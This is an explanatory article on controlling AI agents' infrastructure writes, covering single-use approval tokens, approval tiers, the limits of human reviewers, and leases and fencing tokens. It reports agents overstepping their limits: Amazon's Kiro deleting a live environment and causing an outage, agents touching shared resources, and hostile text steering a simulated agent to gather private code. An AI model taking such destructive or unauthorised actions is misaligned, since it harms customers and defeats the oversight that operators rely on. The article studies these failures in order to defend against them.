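Replacing a token can also let an agent use an approval twice. An operator may need to reissue the approval for node-1 because the first token expired or had too wide a scope. If the new token has its own nonce and the old one remains valid, the agent holds two approvals for one drain. KedgeFlow handles this by separating the token from the allowance, which is the permission to act once. Each replacement retires the old token and shares its allowance, so the issuer can replace the token many times without authorizing a second drain.

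KedgeFlow keeps the allowances in etcd, a database that stores copies on several machines and puts all changes in a single order. To claim an allowance, the broker checks in etcd that the allowance is unclaimed, that this token is its current version, that the nonce is unused, and that the policy and the ownership of the resource are unchanged. If every check passes, etcd marks the allowance and nonce as used and records the attempt in the same atomic step. The allowance stays used even if the broker fails to get a credential or the target rejects the change.

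### The two propositions and their proofs

He and Yu prove two statements about this design. According to the first, at most one attempt can ever claim a given allowance, however many replacement tokens the issuer makes. It has three assumptions:

1. Issuing, replacing and claiming all compare and update the same durable record, each in one atomic step.
2. Nobody can return a used allowance to its unused state.
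3. Every write to a protected resource requires a successful claim.

An allowance can be claimed only once, because a claim succeeds only if the record shows the allowance as unclaimed, and the same step marks it as claimed. Since the steps happen in a single order, every claim after the first successful one fails. Replacing the token doesn't allow a second claim, because replacement also requires an unclaimed allowance and so fails after a claim. If the replacement happens before the claim, the old token is no longer current and a claim with it fails.

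The argument doesn't use the third assumption, but He and Yu need it for the result to have practical value, since counting claims would be pointless if an agent could write without one. The second assumption is easier to break than it sounds. An administrator who restores the database from last night's backup also makes every approval used since then valid again. A company therefore has to keep the record of used approvals out of its ordinary restore procedure or void all outstanding tokens after a restore.

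Under the second proposition, every write that the broker sends is preceded by an independently issued token that matches it exactly, then a successful claim, then an authorization to send, all from the same attempt. This holds even if an attacker controls everything the agent proposes. The assumptions are that the issuer is trustworthy and independent of the agent, that the broker can reliably identify callers, that nobody can forge a signature or find two tokens with the same hash, that the shared record is durable and never reverts to an earlier state, and that every route to the resource passes through these checks.

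This holds because a drain can reach the network only through the broker. The broker sends a request only after authorizing that attempt, and it authorizes an attempt only if the shared record shows a claim with the same token and nonce. Before making the claim, the broker verifies the token's signature and compares every field with the request. Nobody can forge the signature, so the issuer must have signed the token. By the first proposition, no other attempt has claimed the token's allowance.

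The broker verifies that the issuer signed the token but doesn't repeat the review that led to the signature, so it has to trust the issuer. If the issuer signs something the approver never saw, or an attacker takes over the issuer, every later check will pass.

An approval may also be out of date by the time the agent uses it. Wang proves that if ZeroGate accepts a token, a fresh review at that moment would also have allowed the action, under six assumptions: the original approval was sound; the token represents every fact on which it depended; the software sends exactly the request it checked; those facts are still true; the remaining checks are sound; and the claim is atomic and durable. The assumptions about facts are the difficult ones for the drain. Its approval depended on the health of node-2 and node-3, and a token that contains only node-1 and its version cannot show whether the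 other two are still running. A broker has to check that against the live system just before the write.

### What the tests of KedgeFlow measured

He and Yu ran their tests on a single workstation that ran three copies of etcd. In the largest test, 32 or 128 callers tried to claim the same allowance at once. Each caller count was tested with groups of 1, 8 and 32 fresh allowances, for a total of 6,560 attempts on 82 allowances. Exactly one attempt succeeded for each allowance, and the other 6,478 were refused. The test covered only the claims and sent nothing to a target.

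In another test, the researchers ran the whole path against a mock target, a small program that stands in for the real system, and sent 32 simultaneous calls with the same token. One call claimed the allowance and changed the target, and the broker refused the other 31. In further scenarios, they altered the resource, the parameters or the token itself after approval, or presented a token meant for a different broker. The broker rejected each request before claiming anything, so a bad request did not use up the legitimate approval.

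The races mainly test whether He and Yu's code puts all its comparisons into one step, since databases like etcd already guarantee that each step is atomic. That is worth testing, because a broker that looked up the nonce in one step and wrote it in another would probably have failed under 128 simultaneous callers. But the researchers didn't test what happens when machines crash, most copies of the database become unreachable, or an administrator restores an old copy, which are the conditions most likely to break the assumption of a single durable record. The tests also involved no language model. A script issued the harmful requests, so the tests don't measure how often a real agent would make them.

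In the most instructive scenario, the policy was deliberately permissive, and the outcome was bad even though every check worked. The issuer signed a token for an undesirable drain, the broker claimed the token and authorized the request, and the mock target carried out the drain. The token ensured that the drain was the approved one, but comparing a request with its approval cannot detect that the approval was a mistake.

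Two sound approvals can also conflict. The agents that can each drain a different node of the three-node service have separate tokens and allowances, so KedgeFlow would execute both drains. He and Yu say that preventing this would require a shared capacity reservation, which their protocol lacks. KedgeFlow also doesn't detect when two allowances, perhaps issued from two tickets, cover the same job, so the issuer has to notice the duplicate before signing.

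### Approval in tools that companies already use

Few companies run a system like KedgeFlow, but many use tools with an approval step. Three common tools differ in how closely they tie the approval to the write that follows.

| Form | What the approval covers | Who can approve |
|---|---|---|
| Terraform saved plan | A computed list of changes to named resources | Anyone who can apply the file |
| GitHub protected environment | One job, with all its steps | Any one of the listed reviewers |
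| AWS Step Functions task token | One paused task in a workflow | Whoever can return the token through the API |

A Terraform saved plan fixes the content of a change most strictly. According to HashiCorp's *Create a Terraform plan*, Terraform computes the changes, stores them in a file, and later performs only those changes, even on another machine. Whoever applies the file cannot add planning options, because the file already contains the final decisions.

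The plan file also has some protection against reuse. An answer in the HashiCorp forum thread *Question on "Error: Saved plan is stale"* explains that Terraform numbers each snapshot of its records about the infrastructure, and the plan file includes the number of the snapshot it was based on. If the latest snapshot has a different number, Terraform refuses to apply the plan. Applying a plan that changes something produces a new snapshot, so a second attempt with the same file should fail. The check can also reject a plan needlessly, as when the user who opened the thread reported a refusal after another workflow had applied the same configuration with no changes. The safe response is to make a new plan and review it, because a pipeline that automatically plans again and applies the result is applying a plan that nobody approved.

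A saved plan does little to establish who approved it. HashiCorp's *terraform apply command* explains that Terraform treats passing the file as approval and doesn't ask for confirmation, even for deletions. An agent that can run both commands can therefore approve its own plan. To make the file a real approval, a company needs to let the agent create plans but not apply them, store each plan where the agent can't replace it, and give the apply credentials to a separate pipeline that runs after a person has read the plan.

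A company using GitHub's protected environments can list up to six people or teams as reviewers, and one of them must approve a job before it runs, according to GitHub's *deployments and environments*. The approval covers the whole job, so if a step reads the node's name from a file or variable at run time, a reviewer who expected the job to drain node-1 may have approved a drain of node-3. The company can reduce this risk by writing the target into the job itself or by having the job apply a saved plan that the reviewer has seen.

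The ban on self-approval works by comparing accounts, so its effect depends on which account an agent uses. If an agent starts a job through its developer's account, that developer can't approve the job, but if the agent has its own account, the developer who gave it the task can. An agent running on a reviewer's laptop may be able to approve other people's jobs with the reviewer's login.

AWS Step Functions, a service for running multi-step workflows, can pause a workflow until an outside program returns a token that the service generated when the task began (*Create a callback pattern example with Amazon SQS, Amazon SNS, and Lambda*). For approvals, AWS recommends an application that shows the request to a reviewer and returns the token on the reviewer's behalf. The application holds the credentials and must log the reviewer's identity separately. If nobody answers in time, the workflow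 can block the operation.

Unlike an approval token, a task token only identifies the waiting task. Whoever returns it can attach up to 262,144 bytes of JSON, according to AWS's *SendTaskSuccess*, and the next step in the workflow may read its parameters from that JSON. A faulty approval application could then return node-3 for a request that named node-1. The workflow designer can prevent this by setting the parameters before the pause and treating the reply only as a yes or no.

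### One authorization is not one effect

An approval token limits how often the broker may authorize the drain, but it doesn't determine how many times the target carries it out, which can be zero, one or two.

If the broker fails after claiming the allowance but before sending the request, the token is used up and node-1 is still in service. If the target drains the node but its reply never arrives, the drain has happened once, but the broker cannot confirm it. If the network or a software library delivers the same request twice, one claim can lead to two executions. He and Yu state that their propositions count claims and authorizations, not calls to the target or changes to it. They prove at-most-once authorization. An exactly-once effect would mean that the change takes place exactly once, which no record on the broker's side can guarantee.

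The target system has to help ensure that an approved action takes effect only once. Wang's test used an Azure storage feature that creates a file only if no file with that name exists, and then read the contents back to confirm them. That works for a named file, and Wang doesn't extend the claim to payments or email. *Strategies for Deploying AI Agents in Production at Scientific User Facilities* likewise warns that stable operation identifiers do not guarantee exactly-once effects in outside systems.

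Whether a duplicate matters depends on the write. Draining a node that is already empty does little, unless somebody has reopened it since. A second restart interrupts the service again, and repeating a request to add two machines adds four in total. Teams can reduce this risk by having agents request a final state ("run six machines") instead of a change ("add two"), since repeating the request then has no further effect.

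KedgeFlow never gives back a used allowance, even when the outcome is unknown, because returning it would let the agent repeat a write that may already have happened. If the write never took place, the agent still needs a new approval to try again. A drain for planned maintenance can usually wait for that approval, but during an outage the service stays broken in the meantime.

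## Which writes a person should approve

Every approval token needs an issuer's signature, but the issuer can be a policy service that signs without any person seeing the write. The company has to decide in advance which writes a person must approve. If a person has to approve every write, repairs wait in a queue and reviewers stop reading closely. Without any human review, a bad plan that fits the policy goes straight to production.

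### Five properties that can disagree

Five properties of a write bear on whether a person should approve it. Reversibility is whether the team can undo the write. Blast radius is the set of resources and users the write could harm if it is wrong. Data sensitivity depends on what data the write could expose or destroy, since customers' payment records matter more than a cache. Novelty is how rarely the agent has made a similar write in the same setting. Confidence in the diagnosis is how likely the write is to address the real fault.

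Practitioners already weigh similar factors. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115 about how they respond to coding agents' permission requests. Their decisions depended on the action's scope and risk, whether it fitted the task, how well they knew the agent, and where the agent was running.

The changes that are hardest to undo are often not the ones that could harm the most people. Suppose an agent proposes to shorten a timeout on the load balancer that spreads incoming traffic across servers for all of the company's products. One command restores the old value, but every customer may see errors until somebody runs it. Deleting an engineer's scratch disk can't be undone, but it harms nobody else.

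Published rules handle such conflicts differently. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) classifies actions by reversibility and impact. Its approval gate blocks whatever a "deny" rule covers, runs whatever an "allow" rule covers, and sends the rest to a person. In *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), an agent asks a person for approval when its confidence is below a threshold, the action is irreversible, or the cost exceeds a spending limit. This rule is easy to apply because any one condition is enough, but an agent following it would need approval for the scratch disk. A confident agent could change the shared timeout without approval, because the change costs nothing and is easy to reverse.

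### Comparing the loss with the cost of asking

A better rule puts the five properties on one scale: ask a person when the expected loss that review would prevent exceeds the cost of review and delay. In symbols, ask when

p × d × L > R + D

where p is the probability that the write would do harm, d is the probability that the reviewer would stop a harmful write, L is the loss if the harm occurs, R is the cost of the reviewer's time, and D is the cost of waiting. Irreversibility, a wide blast radius and sensitive data all increase L. Novelty and a doubtful diagnosis increase p. The shared timeout now needs approval if enough customers depend on it, and the scratch disk doesn't.

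In *Act or Escalate?*, DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026) prove a simpler version. The expected loss from acting without asking is the error rate times the loss from an error, and the loss from asking is the person's time. An agent with accurate confidence should therefore ask whenever its confidence is below 1 − (loss from a review ÷ loss from an error). If the loss from an error is four times the loss from a review, the threshold is 75%. They assume the person is always right and ignore delay.

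*Knowing When to Ask for Help* (2026) also considers how reliable the helper is, in a setting where a junior model can hand its task to a senior one. When no steps remain, the junior model should ask if its own chance of being right is below q − γ/L, where q is the senior's chance of being right and γ is the penalty for asking. Asking is therefore pointless when the reviewer is no better than the agent at judging the write.

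Three examples with illustrative figures show how the rule works. In each, the reviewer costs $100 an hour and stops half of all harmful writes.

| | Routine restart | Firewall change in an outage | Database deletion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of harm (p) | 0.1% | 10% | 2% |
| Loss if harmful (L) | $500 | $40,000 | $2,000,000 |
| Loss that review prevents (p × d × L) | $0.25 | $2,000 | $20,000 |
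| Reviewer's time (R) | $5 | $7 | $50 |
| Cost of delay (D) | $0 | $600 | $20 |
| Decision | Run it | Ask | Ask |

The restart affects one of several healthy copies of a program. Having a person approve it would cost 20 times what the review saves, and would be worthwhile only if the possible loss exceeded $10,000.

The firewall change is a closer call. A website can't reach its database, and the agent proposes to open the database's port to a range of internal addresses. The outage costs $200 a minute, and the change has a 75% chance of ending it, so each minute of waiting costs $150 on average. A review is worth that cost if it takes four minutes, but not if it takes more than about 13. If the diagnosis had only a 25% chance of being right, each minute of waiting would cost $50, and the team could afford to wait about 39 minutes. Review is also more useful when the diagnosis is doubtful.

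The deletion clearly needs a person's approval. It isn't urgent, the delay costs a day's storage, and review would be worth its cost even if only one such deletion in 14,000 were a mistake.

### From estimates to tiers

A company can estimate the figures for each kind of write from its incident records and use them to sort writes into approval tiers in advance, so that nobody has to do this arithmetic during an outage.

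| Tier | Who agrees | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic | The policy service alone | Restart one of several healthy copies |
| One approver | A person who didn't request the write | Open a database port during an outage |
| Two approvers | Two people who check separately | Delete a production database |
| Forbidden | Nobody, on the agent's write path | Delete the backups, or widen the agent's own permissions |

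AWS recommends a stricter baseline, in which even a low-risk write needs one reviewer. It also suggests considering live signals, such as the time of day or recent anomalies, so a restart at an odd hour could move up a tier.

The agent shouldn't choose a write's tier, because it may misjudge its own accuracy. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju tested eight models on recorded human decisions, such as whether to approve a loan, and the models overestimated their accuracy in 201 of 304 combinations of model and condition. GPT-5-mini's estimates averaged 80%, close to its actual accuracy of 78%, but in individual conditions they ranged from 38 points too low to 27 points too high. None of the tasks involved infrastructure, and newer models may do better, but a company would have to measure that on its own writes.

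AWS advises letting fixed rules make the final decision instead of a language model, but for a different reason. Hostile text in a request could persuade a model to mark it as low-risk. Agents also misjudge blast radius when there is no attacker. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes agents that mistake a shared resource for a test one. The tier should therefore depend on labels in the company's own inventory.

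People won't agree on every boundary. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, had a language model play three reviewers with different attitudes to risk. The "pragmatic" reviewer judged 87 of 125 agent actions safe, and the "cautious" one only 45. Simulated reviewers with assigned attitudes are weak evidence of how much engineers would disagree, but the gap is a good reason to settle the tiers in writing before anyone is on call.

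### The Kiro outage

In mid-December 2025, engineers at AWS let Kiro, Amazon's coding agent, make changes to AWS Cost Explorer, a live service that shows customers what they are spending. Kiro decided it was best to "delete and recreate the environment", and customers lost the service for 13 hours, according to the Financial Times' *Tech giant blames ‘user error, not AI error’ for incident in December*, which cites four people familiar with the matter. The Decoder reports that the outage affected one of AWS's two regions in mainland China.

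Employees told the Financial Times that AWS treated its AI tools as an extension of the operator and gave them the same permissions. A second person would normally have had to approve the changes, but the engineers involved didn't require it. Amazon had also set a target for 80% of its developers to use AI for coding at least once a week. (Huang's essay turns this into 80% of each engineer's weekly work, which is a much stronger demand.)

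Amazon replied that this was "user error, not AI error". It said that the engineer had broader permissions than expected, which it called "a user access control issue, not an AI autonomy issue", and that the involvement of an AI tool was a coincidence. In a public response, Amazon blamed a misconfigured role and said that the interruption affected one service in one of 39 regions and that no customer had enquired about it. It called the interruption "brief" but gave no duration of its own, and it didn't dispute that Kiro had deleted the environment.

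The employees also described an earlier outage involving another Amazon AI tool. Amazon first told the newspaper that this incident hadn't affected a "customer facing AWS service", then publicly called the claim that a second event had affected AWS "entirely false". Too little is known about the incident to draw conclusions from it.

The outage required both the broad role and the agent's bad decision, so calling the agent's part a coincidence is unconvincing. Amazon is right that the role mattered, because without permission to delete the environment, the request would have failed no matter who sent it. The outage also wouldn't have happened if the agent had chosen a smaller repair. Gizmodo accepts that a person could have made the same error, but notes that the agent made this one.

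To judge whether Kiro is more dangerous than an engineer with the same role, Amazon would have to compare how often each deletes a live environment to fix a fault. Amazon said it had seen no evidence that mistakes were more common with AI tools, but it published no counts.

On either reading, deleting a customer-facing environment belongs in the two-approver tier. Amazon's remedy supports this, since it included mandatory peer review for production access as well as staff training. How much peer review helps depends on whether the reviewer sees the planned action, because approving an engineer's access to production doesn't necessarily mean approving a deletion.

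It is also unclear whether Kiro asked the engineer for approval. An AWS spokesperson quoted in PYMNTS's *AWS Denies Report That Service Outage Was Caused by AI Coding Tool* said that Kiro asks for authorization by default and that users configure which actions it may take. Somebody may have turned the prompt off, or the engineer may have accepted it. A senior employee said that engineers let the agent work "without intervention", which suggests that the prompt was off. If the engineer did accept a prompt, the failure would be a more common one.

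### How often reviewers catch a bad write

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, can ask its user for approval before it runs a command. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of these prompts. Most of the commands are probably safe, so that figure alone doesn't show that users are careless. Anthropic therefore hired 1,053 paid testers through a research vendor for a coding study. Partway through each session, the text of one prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session and about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more prompts.

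Anthropic used this result to argue for replacing prompts with an automated classifier, which blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers were in a test environment with nothing of their own at risk, so an engineer guarding a production database would probably do better. The decline within sessions may also be partly an artefact, since testers who reach their fiftieth prompt may be the ones who click fastest. Even so, the assumption that a reviewer stops half of all harmful writes now looks optimistic. If the reviewer stops only 13.6%, reviewing the firewall change would cost $607 and prevent $544 of expected loss, so the team would do better not to request approval. The database deletion would still need review, because the expected loss prevented would far exceed the cost.

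Routine prompts also have a cost beyond the reviewer's time. Suppose the catch rate falls from 17% to 5% over 50 routine prompts, and the next prompt is for the database deletion. The 12-point drop adds an expected loss of 2% × 12% × $2,000,000, or $4,800. That is $96 per routine prompt, compared with $5 for the reviewer's time.

Turan simulated this effect with a reviewer whose reliability starts to fall after 25 reviews. When the system sent all 125 actions to that reviewer, 57% of the dangerous ones got through. Sending only 64% of the actions reduced this to 42%. Turan acknowledges that the result follows from the assumed fatigue, so the simulation shows that too many prompts can make a system less safe, but not how many are too many for real people.

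Anthropic found that users start a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions with permission checks bypassed. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) found that user review contributed to 105 of 290 reported incidents, including 80 in which the user had approved actions automatically.

Showing people fewer approval prompts doesn't guarantee that they read each one more closely. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people from outside the software industry supervised an agent through 18 simulated actions, seven of which went beyond the assigned task. Some participants approved or denied each action individually. Others first set a rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action, and saw an average of 10.9 prompts instead of 18.

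The rule-setters blocked about 40% of the seven actions, compared with 60% among those who saw every prompt. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules and then approved two-thirds of the out-of-scope actions they were asked about. A session of 18 actions is too short to produce much fatigue, and Yan recruited some of the rule-setters after random assignment had ended. Still, the study suggests that a company shouldn't assume reviewers pay more attention to the remaining prompts after it removes the routine ones. The company can check by occasionally inserting a harmless fake request that a careful reviewer would refuse.

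An automated classifier could also approve actions in a person's place, and Anthropic's results favour this for everyday coding. But in Anthropic's earlier evaluation, its classifier let through 17% of 52 real actions in which an agent had exceeded its instructions. In most of these misses, the classifier correctly identified the danger but wrongly classed the action as one the user had agreed to. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure.

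### Showing the effect of a write

Reviewers can miss a harmful change if the approval prompt doesn't show what a command will do. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* counts 31 reports of uninformative approvals, because prompts show the command but not its effect on the files. A request to run "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but approving it authorizes whatever code the script contains.

Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, tested how the information on an approval screen affects which requests people approve. They divided 80 volunteers among four versions of the screen, and each volunteer judged six harmful and six harmless requests. Volunteers who saw a short description of the action approved 55.0% of the harmful requests. Showing the exact tool arguments reduced this to 43.3%, and adding the user's original instruction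 and a full log of earlier events reduced it to 32.5%. The fourth version presented the same facts as the log in a single statement of the action's consequence, and volunteers who saw it approved 24.2% of the harmful requests.

The improvement from the log to the consequence statement could be chance, since the 95% interval for the difference runs from 19.7 points better to 3.8 points worse. Half of the requests the volunteers saw were harmful, which probably made them more suspicious than an engineer who sees one harmful request a year. Median decision time rose from 16 seconds with the short description to 33 with the consequence statement, and approvals of harmless requests fell from 91.7% to 85.8%. Each harmless write that a reviewer refuses adds to the delay term in the decision rule.

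For infrastructure, the natural equivalent is a readable diff, computed from the live system, that lists each setting before and after the change. For a deletion, the screen should also show which services used the resource in the past day and whether the team can restore it. Salerno and colleagues likewise recommend making reversibility clearer. If somebody did accept a prompt from Kiro, a warning that customers were using the environment might have stopped them.

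### Acceptable steps with an unacceptable result

A reviewer who sees an accurate description of one write can still miss the harm it causes when combined with another. Suppose an agent asks on Monday to copy a snapshot of the customer database to a test server, and an engineer approves because the team often tests with real data. On Thursday the agent asks to open the test server to a contractor's IP addresses, and another engineer approves because contractors often use test servers. The contractor can now read every customer's records, although neither engineer approved that access.

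Hossain and colleagues call this a cumulative authorization failure. They built a monitor that records where each file came from and checks new actions against the user's original restriction. They tested it on two small language models, with 120 malicious runs each. Blocking suspicious actions cut unauthorized effects from 52 to 6 for one agent and from 58 to 7 for the other, but it also disrupted four of each agent's 120 harmless runs. The monitor needs a complete record of events, which few companies have across all their tools. It also didn't visibly help reviewers with the hardest cases, in which a violation depended on several linked steps. They approved 7 of 30 such harmful requests whether they saw the log or the consequence statement.

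Another reply is to have the person approve a bounded plan, which is a fixed list of writes with named targets, limits and an end time. The person would then see the snapshot copy and the firewall opening on one page. Anthropic found that Claude Code users reject 39% of plans but only 3% of individual permission requests. The gap suggests that users read plans, but it doesn't measure how many dangers they catch, because they may reject a plan when they prefer a different method.

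A plan can become wrong within days of being approved, so long plans need checkpoints. In *When Should Users Check?*, Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2025) used a model to place checkpoints within office and everyday tasks so as to minimize the expected total time, including the time to redo work after an error. Their 48 participants finished 13.54% faster than when they checked only at the end, and 81% preferred the checkpoints. The model assumes that people can redo a failed step, so for production writes the team should also put a checkpoint before any step that it can't undo, even if the model wouldn't place one there.

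Refusals need to be as broad as approvals. If an engineer refuses to let an agent delete an environment, the agent could propose deleting its machines one at a time. Salerno and colleagues recommend that tools distinguish between rejecting one action and rejecting the whole approach. If the engineer rejects the whole approach, the policy service could refuse all deletions in that environment until the task ends.

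### A second approver, or none

Two-person approval is worth its cost when the possible loss is large. In the database example, the first reviewer misses half of the mistakes. A second reviewer who independently catches half of those prevents another $10,000 of expected loss for $50 of time. If both people read the same misleading summary, the second may catch nothing the first missed. They should check different things, with one comparing the request to the plan and the other looking at the database's recent connections. None of the reviewer studies described here tested pairs, so the size of the benefit is an assumption.

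It is also unclear whether Amazon has extended second approvals beyond production access. In March 2026, after outages on Amazon's shopping site, The Decoder's *Amazon makes senior engineers the human filter for AI-generated code* relayed a Financial Times report that junior and mid-level engineers now needed a senior engineer to approve AI-assisted changes. Amazon told Fortune (2026) that it had no such requirement and that only one of the incidents discussed was related to AI.

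When no approver answers, AWS recommends trying a secondary reviewer before blocking the operation. If silence counted as approval, an agent could get any write through by asking when no approver was available. Blocking the database deletion costs almost nothing, but blocking the firewall change costs $150 a minute.

Taken literally, the decision rule would let the agent open the port at night, because an approver who is asleep will take longer than 13 minutes to respond. That would give the agent the most freedom when the fewest people are watching. It would be safer for engineers to approve a plan during the day that covers only that port and the known internal addresses. The policy service can then apply the plan at night. If the fault needs a broader change, the agent has to wait for the on-call engineer.

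## Leases and the withdrawal of authority

If engineers approve a plan in the afternoon for the policy service to apply that night, the approval needs an end time. Without one, the agent could still open the database port a week later, when the outage is over and nobody remembers the plan. A lease is authority that an issuer grants for a stated time. It lapses unless someone renews it. To end it sooner, an engineer has to revoke it, and some credentials and jobs may keep working for a while after that.

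### The original lease

*Leases* (Gray and Cheriton, 1989) proposed the idea for workstations that kept local copies of files from a central server. A local copy is faster to read, but it goes out of date if another machine changes the file. With a lease, the server guarantees that nobody will change the file for, say, ten seconds without the workstation's approval. If the workstation crashes and can't approve a change, the server waits until the ten seconds are up and then accepts it.

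A short lease limits how long a crashed holder can block others, but the holder has to ask for extensions more often. Gray and Cheriton calculated that if a workstation reads a file R times a second and its lease lasts t seconds, only one read in every 1 + Rt has to involve the server. They measured 0.864 reads a second, so a ten-second lease cuts this traffic to 1 ÷ 9.64, or about 10% of what it would be without leases. Leases longer than ten seconds gained little, since the server's total traffic with ten-second leases was only 4.5% higher than with leases that never ended.

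The holder also has to stop before the issuer gives the authority to someone else, even if their clocks disagree. Gray and Cheriton's formula for the time the holder can actually use is

t_c = max(0, t_s − (m_prop + 2m_proc) − ε)

where t_s is the length of the lease at the server, m_prop is the time a message spends travelling, m_proc is the time a machine needs to process one, and ε is the allowance for clock error. Suppose a lease lasts 60 seconds, the message granting it takes 0.1 seconds in all, and the clocks may differ by two seconds. The holder should then stop after 57.9 seconds. If the delays and the allowance exceed the length of the lease, the holder gets no usable time, but everyone else still has to wait. Gray and Cheriton therefore prefer no lease to a very short one.

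An agent's lease limits what the holder may change, whereas a file lease protects the holder from other people's changes. The trade-off is similar, but ten seconds would be a poor default for an agent's lease because extending it may require an engineer's attention, while extending a file lease takes milliseconds.

### Locks, expiry times and sessions

A lock gives one holder exclusive use of a resource. If the lock has no time limit, a program that crashes while holding it could block every other program forever. *How to do distributed locking* (Kleppmann, 2016) recommends always giving a lock a timeout, which makes it a lease. But not every lease is a lock, since two agents can hold leases to read the same logs.

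A lease can cover many writes, and its issuer can extend it, whereas the expiry time on an approval token limits a single approval. For example, a maintenance lease that ends at 18:00 might let the agent drain node-1, reopen it, and drain it again. A company can still require a single-use token for every write under the lease.

A session is a period of contact, such as a login or a conversation with an agent. It may include several leases, and it may end before any of them do. Closing the chat window doesn't cancel the agent's authority unless the system is built to do that.

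### A paused agent that writes late

Kleppmann describes a program that obtains a lease and then pauses for a long time while its garbage collector frees unused memory. If the pause outlasts the lease, the program may resume and write without detecting that the lease has expired. HBase, a distributed database, used to have this bug. An agent's software can also pause for more ordinary reasons, such as a laptop going to sleep.

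Suppose only the holder of a maintenance lease may drain nodes in the three-node service. At 14:19 agent A's software checks its lease, finds it is valid until 14:20, and freezes. The lease expires, and agent B obtains the next one and drains node-2. At 14:25 A's software resumes at its next instruction, which drains node-1 and leaves the service with one node.

Checking the clock again doesn't solve this problem, because the software could freeze after that check too, or the network could delay the request. Gray and Cheriton's allowance covers a known difference between clocks, not a pause of unknown length. A broker would refuse a late request from A, but the broker could itself freeze between checking the lease and calling Kubernetes. According to the documentation of etcd, the database that KedgeFlow uses for its allowances, the system receiving the write has to do the checking.

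A fencing token makes this possible. It is a number that increases each time the lease changes hands, and the holder sends it with every write:

1. The lease service grants the lease to agent A with the number 41.
2. A's software prepares a request to drain node-1, marks it 41, and freezes.
3. A's lease lapses, and the service grants a new one to agent B with the number 42.
4. B sends 42 to the target, which records it as the highest number so far. B then drains node-2.
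5. A's software wakes up and sends its request, still marked 41.
6. The target compares 41 with 42 and refuses the request.

Hazelcast, which makes software for sharing data between machines, describes the same sequence for its own locks. An engineer can reproduce it with a small demonstration from etcd. The engineer revokes a paused client's lease and starts a second client, which writes successfully. When the first client resumes, the storage program rejects its write because the write carries the old lease's version.

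The refusal depends on the fourth step. If B hadn't yet contacted the target when A woke up, or if nobody had taken over the lease, the highest recorded number would still be 41 and the target would accept A's late drain. A fencing token stops an old holder from interfering with a newer one, but it doesn't enforce the deadline by itself. To enforce it, whoever ends the lease also has to tell the target to refuse 41 from then on.

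The target must also be able to compare the numbers, but AWS's ordinary API calls have no field for a fencing token. On Kubernetes, a company could compare them in an admission webhook like the one in He and Yu's broker design, although the check would happen slightly before the cluster makes the change, leaving a very small gap.

### How long an agent's lease should last

Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa (2026), in *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning*, propose a simple rule for the maximum length of a lease. Each kind of operation gets a weight w according to how much it can change, and the longest lease for it is

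maximum lease = L ÷ w

where L is a constant that the company chooses. They suggest weights of 1 for reading, 3 for writing and 9 for administering, which includes changing permissions. With L set to 60 minutes, an agent may hold read access for 60 minutes and write access for 20. The same formula would give administrative access six minutes and 40 seconds, although their worked example forbids it altogether.

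The agent starts with a small amount of permanent authority and requests more within limits set by its owner. Each minute of extra authority draws on a budget that refills over time, and the agent can return the authority early to stop the deductions. The deduction rate rises with the weight of the operation, with repeated requests, and as the agent gets closer to a forbidden combination of powers.

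Parkinson and colleagues illustrate this with a coding agent that repairs a failed software build. The agent reads the code for six minutes at 1.5 units a minute. It then obtains write access, which raises the price to 14 units a minute, finishes six minutes later, and returns everything. The total is 93 units. Taking read and write access at the start for 20 minutes would have cost 12 units a minute, or 240 units in total.

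Parkinson and colleagues produced these figures with a short simulation and warn against treating them as an empirical result. The comparison also combines savings from returning authority early and from waiting to ask for write access. If the agent had taken both kinds of access at the start but returned them after the same 12 minutes, it would have paid 144 units, so returning authority early accounts for 96 of the 147 units saved and waiting to ask for write access accounts for 51. They acknowledge that it is an open question whether real agents would do either in response to a displayed price.

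A second simulated case shows that a lease can't stop an agent from copying data while it has access. Hostile text leads the agent to collect its user's private code, and the agent obtains read access to eight private repositories. The budget then runs out and the issuer withdraws all eight permissions, more than 40 minutes before their leases would have ended. By then the agent has held each one for at least 11 minutes, long enough to copy the code. The agent can't publish the code because a separate rule forbids any session from combining untrusted text, sensitive data and a channel to the outside.

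Parkinson and colleagues accept that a disclosure can take seconds, and they recommend forbidding any access whose misuse is irreversible, or requiring approval for each use. The same applies to destructive writes. The PocketOS deletion took nine seconds, so a 20-minute write lease would have given the agent more than enough time. Leases are more useful against authority that somebody forgot to remove, like the domain token PocketOS had left in a file.

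### Authority that ends with the subtask

A time limit has to allow for slow work, so the agent often still has authority after it finishes. *Lingering Authority* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) describes PORTICO, a system that sits between a coding agent and its tools and ends each temporary permission when the subtask that justified it is over. In one example, an agent adding a timeout setting to a program needs temporary access to a second file. PORTICO issues a handle, a reference that works only for that file and that grant. When the program's tests pass, PORTICO withdraws the handle and refuses any later attempt to use it.

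The agent can't decide when the subtask has ended. PORTICO ignores the model's claim to be finished and relies on trusted events, such as the result of a test that PORTICO started, a change of phase in the company's workflow software, or a decision by an authenticated person.

The agent's authority for the node drain should last until node-1 is healthy and back in service. If it ended as soon as node-1 was empty, the agent couldn't reopen the node after the operator installed the new kernel. The authority also needs a time limit in case node-1 never returns to service.

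Santos-Grueiro compared PORTICO with a version that granted the same permissions at the same moments but never withdrew them. Both completed the main task in all ten runs. When the agent tried to read the file again afterwards, PORTICO refused all ten attempts, and the other version allowed them all. In six scripted tests, PORTICO blocked every late write, and the other version allowed all six. The result was the same in six more cases where a hostile instruction told a live model to reuse old authority to change files, alter version-control data or contact an outside server.

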